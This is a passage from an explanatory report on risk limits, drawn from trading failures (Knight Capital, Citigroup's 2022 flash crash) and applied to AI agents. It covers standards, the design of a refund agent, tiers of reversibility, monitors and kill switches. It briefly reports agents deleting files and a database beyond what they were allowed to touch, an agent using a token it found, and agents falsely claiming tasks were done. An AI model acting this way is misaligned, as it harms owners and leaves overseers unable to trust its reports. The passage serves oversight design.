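| When staff disconnect after 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 890,000 | $1.5 billion | $102 million |
| As it happened | 45 minutes | 4 million | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

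The early losses would probably have been smaller still, because Knight's trading moved prices against it as the position grew. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading volume and the price moved by more than 10%.

Even the loose cap would have prevented over 98% of the loss, and it would be less likely than a tight cap to stop trading by mistake. An account that normally collects stray trades might exceed $2 million on a busy day, and a false stop would cut off customers at a firm handling a tenth of the market. A firm needs a cap that ordinary business rarely reaches and a runaway program reaches quickly. The gap between ordinary and runaway trading was enormous here, so the cap didn't have to be exact.

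### The American rules

Knight was already subject to a rule against this kind of failure. The SEC adopted the market access rule in November 2010 for brokers with direct access to exchanges. It covers the broker's own trades and those of customers who trade through it, and works in four steps:

1. Before trading, the broker sets a credit limit for each customer and a capital limit for itself. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) also calls for finer limits, for example by sector or security, where appropriate.
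2. As each order arrives, software must block it if it would break those totals, if its price or size is out of bounds, or if it looks like a duplicate. The software must also block orders that the customer isn't allowed to place.
3. After each trade, surveillance staff receive an immediate report.
4. At least once a year, the broker reviews the controls and its chief executive certifies that they comply.

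The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) requires a broker to keep its risk management controls under its "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions. Otherwise a customer could loosen its own limits.

Knight's failure shows how a firm can follow such a procedure and miss its purpose. Its compliance staff listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but never considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive signed a certificate stating only that Knight had "processes" to comply. Ten months before the disaster, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one desk kept quoting prices from test data. It fixed that desk's system but didn't ask whether other systems could send faulty orders.

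Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first case under the rule. The penalty was less than 3% of what Knight lost to the fault, so it is very unlikely to have been the main deterrent for other brokers. Some brokers still set their limits badly. In *Market Access Rule*, FINRA, the private body that oversees US brokers, reports that some firms left certain types of order out of their price checks, set unreasonable thresholds, or relied on a vendor's tools without understanding them.

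Exchanges apply limits of their own. Since 2013 each US-listed share has had a price band around its average price over the previous five minutes, usually 5% either way for large companies. If such a share has averaged $100, nobody can trade it below $95 or above $105. If the market stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. Market-wide halts, often called circuit breakers, depend on how far the S&P 500 has fallen from the previous day's close. A 7% fall stops all share trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall stops it for another 15, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day.

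Price bands and trading halts protect the market, but they would have been a poor substitute at Knight for a capital limit, which protects the firm and those who deal with it. A price band reacts only when the price moves, and in most of the 154 stocks Knight could have kept buying at fairly normal prices while its losses grew.

### The European rules

The EU's rules for trading firms are more specific. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known in the industry as RTS 6, names the controls a firm using trading algorithms must have. The last column of the table applies each control to the Knight fault.

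| Control | How it works | Likely effect at Knight |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Blocks or cancels orders outside a set price range | Small at first, since most orders were near the market price |
| Maximum order value and volume | Blocks any single order that is unusually large | None, since the average trade was about 100 shares |
| Message limit | Caps the number of orders, changes and cancellations a firm sends | Large, if the cap was close to normal traffic |
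| Execution throttle | Disables a strategy after a set number of repeats, until a designated employee turns it back on | Large, since the fault was an endless repeat |
| Kill function | Cancels all of a firm's unexecuted orders at once | Limited, since it cannot undo completed trades |
| Real-time alert | Warns staff within five seconds of the event | About 7,400 trades and $850,000 lost before the warning |

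A size limit and a kill switch, the controls people think of first, would have helped Knight the least. Each of its orders was harmless on its own, and the damage came from how many there were, so a limit on order size alone would not have protected the firm.

The five-second alert also depends on people responding to it. RTS 6 requires both the trader in charge and an independent risk team to monitor trading as it happens and to act as soon as possible after an alert. This monitoring has the weaknesses of all live supervision, and RTS 6 sensibly makes it a backup to controls that work without human attention.

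Exchanges have parallel duties under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), which requires them to manage volatility, run checks before and after trades, and set policies for suspending a member's access and cancelling trades. An order therefore has to pass checks set by both the trading firm and the exchange, which have different interests, and the exchange may catch a mistake in the firm's settings before it reaches the market.

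### A $444 billion typing error

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London brokerage wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. The trader typed the amount into the field for the number of units instead of the value, creating an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies. The resulting plunge in share prices, often called the Nordic flash crash, affected exchanges in 13 countries.

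Citigroup's software used hard limits, which traders call hard blocks, and soft blocks, which only show a warning that the trader can dismiss. The order set off 711 warnings, 65 of them hard blocks, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises large financial firms. The software listed them all in one pop-up window that showed 18 lines at a time. The trader dismissed the soft warnings without scrolling down.

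The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), from the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates conduct in UK markets, follows the money through the remaining controls.

| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| The trader enters the basket at 8:56 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks in the order-entry system stop $248 billion | $196 billion left |
| The trader clicks "OK" on a final confirmation showing the total, and the execution system blocks seven orders | $189 billion left |
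| The execution system suspends 242 orders while selling is under way | $163 billion suspended |
| The trader notices the mistake and cancels at 9:10 | $1.4 billion sold |

The controls blocked or suspended about 94% of the order, and the trader cancelled nearly all of the rest. The amount sold was still 24 times what the trader had intended. An index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4% within five minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it about £62 million in total.

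Citigroup had no hard block on the total value of a basket in London, although its New York desk had introduced one in 2013. London had a hard limit of $2 billion for each company's shares, which was 34 times the value of the entire intended basket. The average order in the mistaken basket was about $1.3 billion, below that limit. Citigroup later cut the limit to $250 million. When markets became volatile at the start of the Covid pandemic, it had also loosened a control that suspends live orders, and it then failed to review whether the new level was still suitable.

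Live monitoring did not stop the order. One team was on leave and had handed its work to another, which didn't respond to 284 alerts. A separate team's software had filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts, and that team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

The trader had time to notice because the algorithm spread the sale over the rest of the day, and after 14 minutes only a small fraction of the order had reached the market. The slow sale served much the same purpose as Railway's grace period for deletions.

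### What ESMA now expects

The crash prompted a review of trading firms' controls across the EU. That review led the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) to publish its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* in February 2026. The briefing isn't binding, but it explains how national regulators should interpret RTS 6.

Hard blocks are compulsory, and soft blocks are strongly recommended. ESMA doesn't count a block as hard if a trader or trading desk can override it, and traders mustn't be able to get round it by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones. A soft block should take real effort to dismiss, such as typing the order again. That would have made it considerably harder to dismiss 646 soft blocks in London, though it might frustrate traders on a normal day. RTS 6 allows a firm to release a blocked order in exceptional circumstances, but only for a specific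 trade, after the risk team has verified it and a designated person has authorised it.

Checks must cover the whole order as well as its slices. Suppose a customer wants to buy 500 shares, the firm's software sends the order in slices of 100, and the size limit is 1,000. If the software gets stuck and sends 10,000 slices, it buys a million shares even though every slice passes the check. A check on the running total would stop it at the sixth slice. This is essentially what went wrong at Knight. ESMA therefore expects limits on the original ("parent") order, limits on each slice ("child" order), and a check that the slices don't add up to more than the parent.

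Firms must retest an algorithm after any material change, and ESMA warns that many small adjustments can add up to one. Suppose a firm retests only when a change makes typical orders at least 5% larger. If it increases order size by 3% every month, orders will be 43% larger after a year without any retest. The firm can avoid this by comparing the algorithm with the last version that passed a test instead of last month's version. The briefing lists retraining a machine-learning component among the changes that should make a firm consider retesting.

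The limits need the same attention. ESMA expects firms to test their controls before use and after any event suggesting that they have failed, and to count how often each one triggers. The count is easy to keep and can help show whether a limit is set badly. Traders probably learn to ignore a limit that triggers every hour, and one that has never triggered may be too high, like Citigroup's $2 billion limit.

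### Do pauses work?

The recovery after CME's five-second pause is the best-known evidence that automatic pauses help. It is a single case, and prices might have recovered anyway, since the E-Mini had become very cheap by 2:45. But the timing is hard to dismiss as coincidence, and it fits the explanation that buyers existed but needed a moment to return.

The main objection to automatic halts is that they can cause the panic they are meant to prevent. If traders expect trading to stop at a certain price, they have a reason to sell before the price falls that far, and their selling brings the halt closer. Economists call this the magnet effect. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam's *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994) set out the theory and showed that a circuit breaker can make prices more volatile and a halt more likely.

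China seems to provide a real example. In January 2016 it began halting trading for 15 minutes if its main share index fell by 5%, and closing the market for the day if the fall reached 7%. The index hit both limits on the first day of trading and again three days later, when it reached the second limit within about two minutes of trading resuming. That whole session lasted less than half an hour. Regulators suspended the system that evening.

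The American halts have a better record. They triggered on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and each time trading resumed after 15 minutes and the market did not reach the second limit. A working group of exchanges and trading firms judged in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market. This is modest evidence, because the group's members run that market and nobody can observe the same days without the halts. Still, the American record suggests that China's problem was partly the design of its halts. A 5% limit was close to the normal movements of a volatile market, and the final limit was only two percentage points lower, so anyone who waited after the first halt risked being unable to sell.

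Pauses in individual shares can cause trouble even when each one works correctly. On 24 August 2015, price bands triggered nearly 1,300 trading pauses in US shares and funds. Many of the funds held baskets of shares, and traders struggled to price them while some of those shares weren't trading. Similarly, in May 2010, firms' separate pauses removed buyers from the market.

The evidence is much stronger for limits on a single firm's orders than for halts across a market. A cap at Knight Capital would have blocked its orders past a set limit whatever other traders did, but a market halt works only if it changes what thousands of people and programs do next.

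### What carries over to AI

The magnet effect should concern AI developers less than exchanges. It occurs when many traders rush to trade before a limit stops them, whereas an AI agent that reaches its cap usually has no rivals trying to act first. Other features of trading are harder to reproduce.

Trading software can count shares, orders and dollars, which all roughly measure how much harm a fault can do. Counts can also limit some AI failures. The agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds would have reached a cap of 100 deletions in about a fifth of a second. But the agent at PocketOS destroyed a company's database with one command, which would not have triggered any message limit or throttle because the damage didn't depend on the number of actions. For such actions, an organisation has to limit what the agent may access, using the spending and permission limits set out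 in operating procedures for agents.

A trading firm can also check every order at a single gateway, because all orders must pass through a connection to an exchange. An AI agent may act through a browser, a command line, an email account and a payment service. The company can route all of these through one checkpoint, but it has to build that checkpoint, and an agent that finds an access token in an unrelated file may be able to bypass it. Where a check sits matters as much as whether it exists. Knight had controls at several points in its systems, but the fault arose after the last of them.

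Finally, most trading mistakes can be reversed at a price. Knight could sell the shares it had bought, and exchanges can cancel clearly erroneous trades, but an AI agent cannot take back a confidential email it has sent. Stopping is also simpler in trading, where a blocked order leaves the firm roughly where it was. An agent that stops halfway through moving a customer database may leave it unusable, so designers of automatic stops for agents need to decide what state the system should stop in.

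Trading also offers a model for the institution that checks the limits. Proposals made in 2026 would create a body for AI similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation funded by its member firms. Under the SEC's supervision, FINRA writes rules for US brokers, inspects them and can fine or expel them. The model is attractive because such a body can hire specialists and update detailed rules faster than a legislature can. FINRA's findings on the market access rule show that the work includes going into firms and asking why a threshold is so high.

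The analogy is weakest on enforcement. A firm generally has to join FINRA to act as a broker for the American public, so expulsion closes its business. An AI company needs no such membership, and anyone can run an openly available model without asking its developer. A similar body for AI would need a law making membership a condition of something valuable, such as selling to governments or banks. It would also need a public regulator above it to guard against members writing rules for their own convenience.

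Another 2026 proposal is for Britain's FCA to use AI to help supervise firms. The Citigroup case offers some support for this, since people and crude filters missed hundreds of relevant alerts. An AI system could compare every firm's limits with its normal trading and flag a $2 billion threshold on a desk that sells baskets of $58 million. It would help much less during a crash. The Citigroup trader cancelled the order after 14 minutes, and within that time a regulator would have had to receive the data, recognise the error and reach the right person at the firm.

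## Standards and operating procedures for AI agents

Unlike a broker using trading software, a shop that lets an AI agent answer customers and pay refunds has no list of legally required limits to look up, so it has to take its limits from a standard, a contract or its own judgement. A standard is a published set of requirements or guidance, usually written by a committee of experts from companies, public bodies and other interested groups. It affects a machine only after several other people have acted on it.

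### How a standard becomes a control

1. A standards body writes the text. It may finish too late, or give too much weight to companies that can afford to send experts.
2. A law or contract refers to it. A regulator may accept the standard as evidence of compliance, or a large customer may refuse to buy without a certificate. Otherwise, following the standard is optional.
3. An organisation turns it into a procedure. A general requirement to restrict access becomes a rule that the refund agent cannot change a customer's bank details. An organisation that only copies out the general requirement has gained nothing.
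4. An auditor compares the procedure with the standard, then compares what staff and machines did with the procedure. An auditor who skips the second comparison is only checking paperwork.

EN 18286, the first European standard for the EU's AI Act, covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises the design, testing, documentation and monitoring of its AI systems. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, when the EU's Official Journal published a reference to it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Before such a reference is published, the Commission reviews whether the standard accurately reflects the law, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains.

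That reference gives providers a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the matching requirements of the Act. Providers may choose not to follow the standard, but they must then show compliance another way. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents the legal certainty from this presumption as one of the standard's main benefits.

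The fourth step is weaker than it sounds because, for most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, the provider assesses its own system without an outside auditor. Public authorities can demand the documentation afterwards, and in some cases the source code.

### The AI Act and its late standards

The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring. High-risk uses, such as sorting job applications or scoring credit, must meet requirements on risk management, data, event logs, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Some other systems are subject only to transparency rules, such as telling people that they are dealing with a machine. The rest face no new rules. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, the large models on which most agents run. The Act divides duties between the provider, which builds a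 system, and the deployer, which uses it.

A system can be high-risk because of what people use it for or because it is part of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device. The EU has postponed both sets of rules:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring, credit and critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
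| AI in products under EU safety law | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The bans have mostly applied since February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models since August 2025.

Late standards helped cause the postponement. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver them by April 2025. The two bodies missed that deadline and then missed the Commission's new one, which the Council of the EU gives as August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Union law that changed the dates, lists the delay among the reasons compliance had become a heavier burden than expected. In October 2026, EN 18286 was still the only one of these standards in force, according to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament briefing updated that month.

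The cybersecurity standard may matter most for agents because it deals with what a system has permission to do. It went out for public comment in May 2026, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* gives a publication date of January 2027.

To speed up the development of standards, CEN and CENELEC will skip the final vote on six of the most delayed drafts if the public consultation goes well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls the measure exceptional and temporary, and says comments from the consultation will go into the next version. Providers will therefore get a text sooner, but it may contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

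### Work outside the EU

ISO/IEC 42001 is a 2023 international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Independent auditors can certify a company against it, which makes it useful in contracts, but it gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. *AI Agents Under EU Law* argues that it cannot replace EN 18286, which covers risks to people outside the organisation rather than risks to the organisation itself.

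A shop will soon notice if its AI agent grants refunds too readily, because the shop loses money. It has less reason to look for wrongful refusals, which save it money at customers' expense. ISO/IEC 42001 calls for an assessment of effects on individuals and society, but a certificate of conformity alone is weak evidence that anyone has looked hard at the refusals.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was still at an early stage of its work on AI agents in the spring of 2026. It published a request for information in January and launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February. The questions covered malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads, agents that satisfy the wording of a goal while defeating its purpose, and how to give agents identities that other systems can check.

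Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 22 January 2026. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as the first of its kind. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists its four parts: assessing and limiting risks in advance, making people meaningfully accountable, putting technical controls in place, and enabling users to act responsibly.

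Singapore's framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. This includes agents they buy from someone else. Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* reports that the authority updated the framework on 20 May.

### One refund agent, step by step

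An online shop might use an AI agent that pays about 300 refunds a day, averaging $40. The AI Act would require little of the shop. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, customer service agents must tell people that they are dealing with AI, but the high-risk rules don't apply unless the agents feed into decisions such as credit or insurance. Data protection law would also apply. Beyond these requirements, the shop would adopt the following procedure by choice, or because its insurer or payment company insisted.

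| Step | The shop's rule | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Named owner | The head of customer service can switch the agent off without asking anyone | Several people see a fault and nobody acts |
| Permitted tools | The agent can read orders and refund the card that paid, up to the price paid | It deletes records or pays a stranger |
| Spending cap | $20,000 a day in total | A repeating fault drains the account |
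| Rate limit | 60 refunds an hour | A fault does its damage before staff notice |
| Required approval | Staff approve any refund over $100 | A customer talks the agent into a large payment |
| Staged release | 5% of customers for two weeks, then everyone | A fault that testing missed reaches all customers at once |
| Retesting | Staff rerun 500 past cases after every change | A new model version mishandles cases that the old one got right |
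| Shutdown drill | The owner switches the agent off every three months | The off-switch fails when the shop needs it |

The owner needs information as well as authority. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model's developer knows its weaknesses but not how customers will use it, while the user knows the job but may never hear about the weaknesses. The shop can partly fix this with a contract that requires the provider to report known faults and give notice before changing the model.

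Limits on an agent's tools must be enforced outside the model. *AI Agents Under EU Law* argues that an instruction such as "do not delete files" is not a security control, because the model may ignore it or a malicious message may override it. The software connecting the agent to the payment system should offer no delete command. It should also tie each request to the customer making it, so that nobody can use the agent to reach another person's order. Credentials that expire after one action would have removed much of the danger at PocketOS, where an agent found a powerful token in an unrelated file.

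The spending cap limits how much the shop can lose in a day, while the rate limit slows the loss so that a person has a fair chance of noticing it. If a fault makes the agent pay one $40 refund every second, the shop loses $144,000 in an hour with neither limit. With only the cap, payments stop at $20,000, after 500 refunds and a little over eight minutes. If the shop adds the rate limit, the same 500 refunds take more than eight hours, and the loss in the first hour is $2,400. Both limits are set above normal refund activity, but after a product recall the agent would reach them and honest customers would have to wait for staff.

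The approval rule addresses a weakness that agents have already shown. Gardhouse and colleagues recount that when Anthropic's Claude ran an office vending machine, it offered steep discounts to employees who asked and failed to detect that they were exploiting it. Customers have a stronger reason than those employees did to exploit a refund agent.

A staged release is likely to reveal common faults but can easily miss rare ones. When the agent serves 5% of customers, it pays about 15 refunds a day, or 210 in two weeks. If staff check every refund, they have an 88% chance of seeing at least one mistake when the agent gets one in 100 wrong, but only a 19% chance when it gets one in 1,000 wrong. The shop therefore still needs its caps after the trial ends.

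This procedure works largely because the job is narrow. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, note that engineers can run a car's fuel injection without live supervision because they know the system well enough to define its limits for every relevant situation. They argue that nobody can fully design such limits where the context changes or the range of possible actions is open. A company is therefore better off with one agent that can only pay refunds and another that can only book couriers than with a single agent that can do anything an employee can.

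### When the agent changes

The rule about retesting assumes that somebody knows when the agent has changed. The AI Act has a similar idea, "substantial modification": a change that the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. *AI Agents Under EU Law* applies it to three kinds of change:

- An agent that chooses among tools the provider has already tested and documented hasn't been modified at all.
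- If an agent goes on learning from the cases it handles, and the provider didn't test for this, the result may count as a substantial modification.
- An agent can also drift, for example as its stored memory grows or as it finds new ways to combine its tools.

Drift is hard to catch because an agent's behavior can change without an update, so a rule that requires retesting after every update misses it. Suppose the refund agent keeps notes on past customers and, after several thousand notes, begins to pay people who sound angry. To catch this, the shop should also retest on fixed dates and compare the results with those of the last version it approved. ESMA similarly warns trading firms about small adjustments that add up. The shop should also save dated copies of the agent's memory, tools and settings so that staff who find a problem can tell whether the agent has changed or has always behaved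 that way.

The paper concludes that providers cannot lawfully sell a high-risk agent in the EU if they cannot trace its drift. This is one group's legal interpretation, and it predates the postponement, so it will matter from December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act. Gardhouse and colleagues see a deeper mismatch. They think the Act is based on the assumption that a system has clear boundaries and fairly stable risks when it goes into use, which suits a CV-sorting program better than an agent that adapts.

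### Let reversible actions run and make irreversible ones wait

Staff cannot review everything AI agents do, so an organization needs a rule for which actions may go ahead without prior review. The best rule is based on whether an action can be undone, because that determines whether a later check can still help.

| Tier | Refund agent's actions | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Run freely | Read an order, look up the returns policy | Event log only |
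| Run, then sample | Issue a refund of up to $100, which the shop holds overnight before paying | Staff review 15 of each day's 300 |
| Wait | Issue a refund over $100, send an email accepting legal blame | A person approves first |
| Blocked | Delete records, change bank details | The agent has no tool for it |

Reviewing 15 of 300 refunds is a 5% sample, so on average the agent will make 20 wrong refunds for each wrong one that reviewers see, whatever its error rate. At $40 each, those 20 refunds total $800, which a shop can bear. If each mistake were a leaked medical record, the same sample would be far too small.

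The overnight hold makes the second tier possible because a pending payment is much easier to cancel than money is to recover once it has reached a customer's card. When a reviewer finds a mistake in the afternoon, the shop can search the day's other pending refunds for the same fault. Railway did much the same when it extended its 48-hour grace period for deletions. Before requiring approval for an irreversible action, an organisation should ask whether a delay would make the action reversible.

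Having agents wait for human review before irreversible actions is practical because few actions need it. Anthropic found that 0.8% of its agents' tool calls appeared irreversible. In the earlier example of 1,000 agents taking 60,000 actions an hour, that would be 480 actions. At 30 seconds each, four reviewers on duty could check them, whereas checking every action would take 500. The true share could be higher, and 30 seconds is short for a serious decision, but even ten times as many reviewers, or 40, would be far fewer than 500.

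Reed and colleagues argue that supervision after the event no longer manages risk once an AI acts autonomously. This is true for the third tier, but in the second a late check can still prevent the loss.

Sorting actions by whether they can be undone takes judgement. Shi and DiFranzo observe that a company can restore its code after a bad change but cannot recall a message that the change sent out. Refusals are easy to overlook. The shop can reverse a wrongful refusal only if it finds out about it, and a discouraged customer may never complain, so the daily sample should include refusals as well as payments.

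### Hold one action and carry on with the rest

*AI Agents Under EU Law* proposes that the software pause only the steps that depend on the approval decision, while the rest of the task continues.

Suppose a customer wants to return a $400 camera and also asks about a late parcel. The agent plans five steps:

1. Refund $400.
2. Email the customer to confirm the refund.
3. Close the refund request in the accounts.
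4. Trace the late parcel.
5. Tell the customer when the parcel will arrive.

The first step needs approval. The second and third use its result, so the software holds them as well. The fourth and fifth don't depend on it, so the software runs them immediately, and the customer hears about the parcel within minutes even if a manager takes three hours to look at the refund. When the manager approves the refund, the software checks the held steps against current information before it runs them. Without that check, the shop would pay twice if the customer had already got the $400 back through their bank.

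The paper argues for a design but reports no trial of it. The design's weak point is how the software recognises a dependency. It would suspend only steps that use data from the held action, but people also connect some steps that share no data. If the agent also planned to send a returns label, that step would need no data from the refund and would go ahead. The customer would reasonably take the label as a promise of a refund, post the camera, and then learn that the manager had refused. The shop would have to mark such links by hand for its most common tasks, and hold the whole task when it isn't sure whether the steps are linked.

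### Who watches the monitor

A monitor that flags suspicious actions is only as good as the decisions that people make about it.

The head of customer service wants customers to get their money quickly and so has a reason to set a high threshold for alerts, while the finance team has a reason to set a low one because it pays for the mistakes. It is safer to let finance set the threshold, or at least to require its agreement, and to record who changes it and why. At Citigroup, staff loosened a control during the pandemic and failed to review it afterwards.

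An alert also needs a recipient who can act on it. Knight Capital's 97 emails went to a group that generally didn't read them. The shop could send each alert to one person on duty with the power to pause the agent, then to a second person after 15 minutes. If neither responds, the agent should pause automatically.

Misses are the hardest part to measure, because a monitor produces no record of them. Suppose that in a month the agent pays 9,000 refunds and the monitor flags 150, of which 40 turn out to be wrong. Staff also check a random 450 of the 8,850 unflagged refunds and find three wrong ones. If the rest are similar, the monitor missed about 59 bad refunds and caught only about 40% of the total. With just three mistakes in the sample, this estimate is rough, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 75%, but it is still far more informative than a count of alerts.

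AI developers have the same difficulty, with much more at stake. If a developer reported that its monitors catch nearly all dangerous behaviour but omitted several cases they missed from the public version of its report, a customer who read only that version would overestimate how well the monitors work. This is a good reason to give outside reviewers access to confidential material.

An agent could also do consistently worse work on one kind of task than on another. A monitor that checks one result at a time may miss this, because a single mediocre result may not look wrong. Organisations also need to compare results across many tasks, just as the shop would need to compare refusal rates between groups of customers.

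It also matters who built the monitor. Shi and DiFranzo warn about systems that produce both the work and the evidence that the work is sound. Of the 63 public papers and documents they examined, 37 clearly described records of what an agent had done, but only four clearly described a check independent of the agent.

### Paperwork, delay and switches that fail

Critics fear that organisations will produce documents without becoming safer. Manheim and Homewood cite a warning that human oversight can become an "empty procedural shell". Knight's chief executive certified that its controls were in order when a basic one was missing. Companies may also shape the standards they will later have to meet. A complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU bodies, alleged that big technology companies dominated the committee writing the AI standards, and that the public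 could not see who its members were or read its minutes.

The consumer organisation ANEC helped write EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). But its involvement doesn't answer the complaint about secrecy. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced in November that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho wanted the process to be more open.

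Asking for measurements is the better reply to the charge of empty paperwork. An auditor can ask how long the last shutdown drill took, how many planted mistakes the reviewers caught, and when somebody last changed the spending cap. A company can still falsify the answers, but it cannot produce them just by writing a policy.

The objection that standards lag behind the technology is correct for the EU. *AI Agents Under EU Law* notes that the most thorough surveys of attacks on agents appeared too late for the working drafts of the cybersecurity standard, and that in April 2026 there was no internationally agreed definition of an AI agent. The late standards caused a shortage of guidance and also delayed the law.

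Singapore updated its framework within four months, which is much easier when the text is voluntary and following it creates no legal presumption of compliance. Its experience suggests a partial answer. Governments could put lasting duties in law, such as naming an owner and testing the off-switch, and leave fast-changing details to guidance that an agency can revise several times a year. Businesses can also set some limits without waiting for a European standard, as when a shop caps its refunds.

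A kill switch may also not be enough to stop an agent. Switching off the model doesn't cancel payments it has already queued or tasks it has passed to other agents. Returning to an earlier model doesn't undo what the new one did, and the provider may have withdrawn the earlier version. Shi and DiFranzo found a clear account of recovery in only two of their 63 sources. An agent's own report may be wrong too. *AI Agents Under EU Law* describes tests in which agents said they had finished tasks when the system's state showed they had not.

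For these reasons, the shop should practise shutting the agent off by cancelling its access at the payment company, which works whatever the agent does next. It should then check the payment company's records instead of asking the agent what it paid. Suppose the owner cancels access at 10:00 during a drill and the last queued refund goes out at 10:07. At one refund a minute, that delay would cost about $280 in a real emergency. The shop can accept that loss or ask the payment company for a shorter queue. The drill should continue until staff have handled the waiting customers by hand, because an owner who doubts that staff can cope without the agent will hesitate to switch it off.

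## Logs that let people reconstruct what a machine did

When a machine acts too fast for anyone to watch, its event log may be the only way to find out afterwards what happened. Aviation has depended on such records since the 1950s, and most proposals for logging robots and AI agents borrow from the flight recorder.

### The flight recorder

In 1953 and 1954 three de Havilland Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in flight. Investigators had wreckage but no record of the final minutes. David Warren, an Australian scientist who worked on the problem, proposed a device that would record the pilots' voices and instrument readings and survive a crash. Data recorders became compulsory on large American airliners in 1958. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) reports that early models scratched five measurements, such as altitude and airspeed,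 into metal foil, and that modern ones record more than 1,000.

An airliner's flight data recorder keeps at least the last 25 hours of instrument readings, control positions and autopilot settings. Its cockpit voice recorder has usually kept only the last two hours of sound, recording over anything older. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight, and the crew landed safely. Nobody switched off the voice recorder in time, so it recorded over the audio of the whole event. Congress voted that year to require voice recorders to keep 25 hours as well.

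A flight recorder's memory sits in an armoured case that can survive an impact of 3,400 times the force of gravity and an hour in a fire at 1,100°C. The case protects only what the device recorded. Both recorders on the Jeju Air 737 that crashed in South Korea in December 2024 stopped about four minutes before the crash, apparently because the aircraft had lost power.

Official investigators take custody of the recorders, so the airline doesn't decide what investigators may see. US law forbids the National Transportation Safety Board from publishing cockpit voice recordings, though it may publish a transcript of the relevant parts. Without limits like these, pilots would have good reason to object to a microphone in the cockpit.

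### A black box for robots

Winfield and Jirotka (2017) argued in *The case for an ethical black box* that robots should carry a device that continuously records what they sense and their internal status, so that investigators can work out how and why a robot caused an accident. They call the device "ethical" because they think it would be irresponsible to put a robot among people without one.

The 2022 paper turned this into a draft standard for social robots, which deal directly with people. The standard specifies three kinds of record.

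| Record | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Meta data (one record) | The robot's name and maker, the recorder's version, and a responsible person's contact details |
| Data data (one record) | The number of stored records, and the dates and times of the oldest and newest |
| Robot data (many records) | The robot's own clock time, motor commands and actual positions, battery level, sensor readings, sound clips, camera images, users' commands, the robot's replies, and its decisions with reasons |

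The robot sends data to the recorder but receives none back, so the recorder cannot affect the robot's behaviour. Most robot-data fields are optional, including the one for the reason behind a decision, which is often what an investigator most wants to know.

A recorder needs enough room to keep its records of an accident until someone can retrieve them. *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues, 2020) describes an imaginary accident in which a neighbour finds an elderly woman collapsed at home, with bruised legs, while her care robot wanders about. Investigators would need to find out whether the robot knocked her over and why it didn't call for help. The draft standard suggests recording movement every two seconds and a camera image every ten, or about six records every ten seconds. At that rate, a recorder with room for 400 records, the number in one of the draft's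 examples, would start overwriting them after 11 minutes. If the robot kept running and the neighbour arrived an hour after the fall, the recorder would already have overwritten its records of the fall.

An aircraft's recorders usually stop when it crashes, but a robot or an AI agent may keep working for hours after it has done harm. Its recorder therefore needs either much more memory or a trigger that protects the relevant records from being overwritten. For this robot, the trigger could be that its owner has stopped moving.

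Winkle and colleagues also designed a test of whether the records are good enough. An actor would play the woman, and a neighbour and a paramedic would find her without knowing about the accident in advance. Investigators from outside the project would then get the robot's data and the witnesses' statements, and have one day to say what had happened. The paper only plans the test and reports no results, but the method would suit any company that uses AI agents. The company could plant a fault in a test system, give the log to staff who don't know what the fault is, and see whether they find it.

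### Recorders in cars

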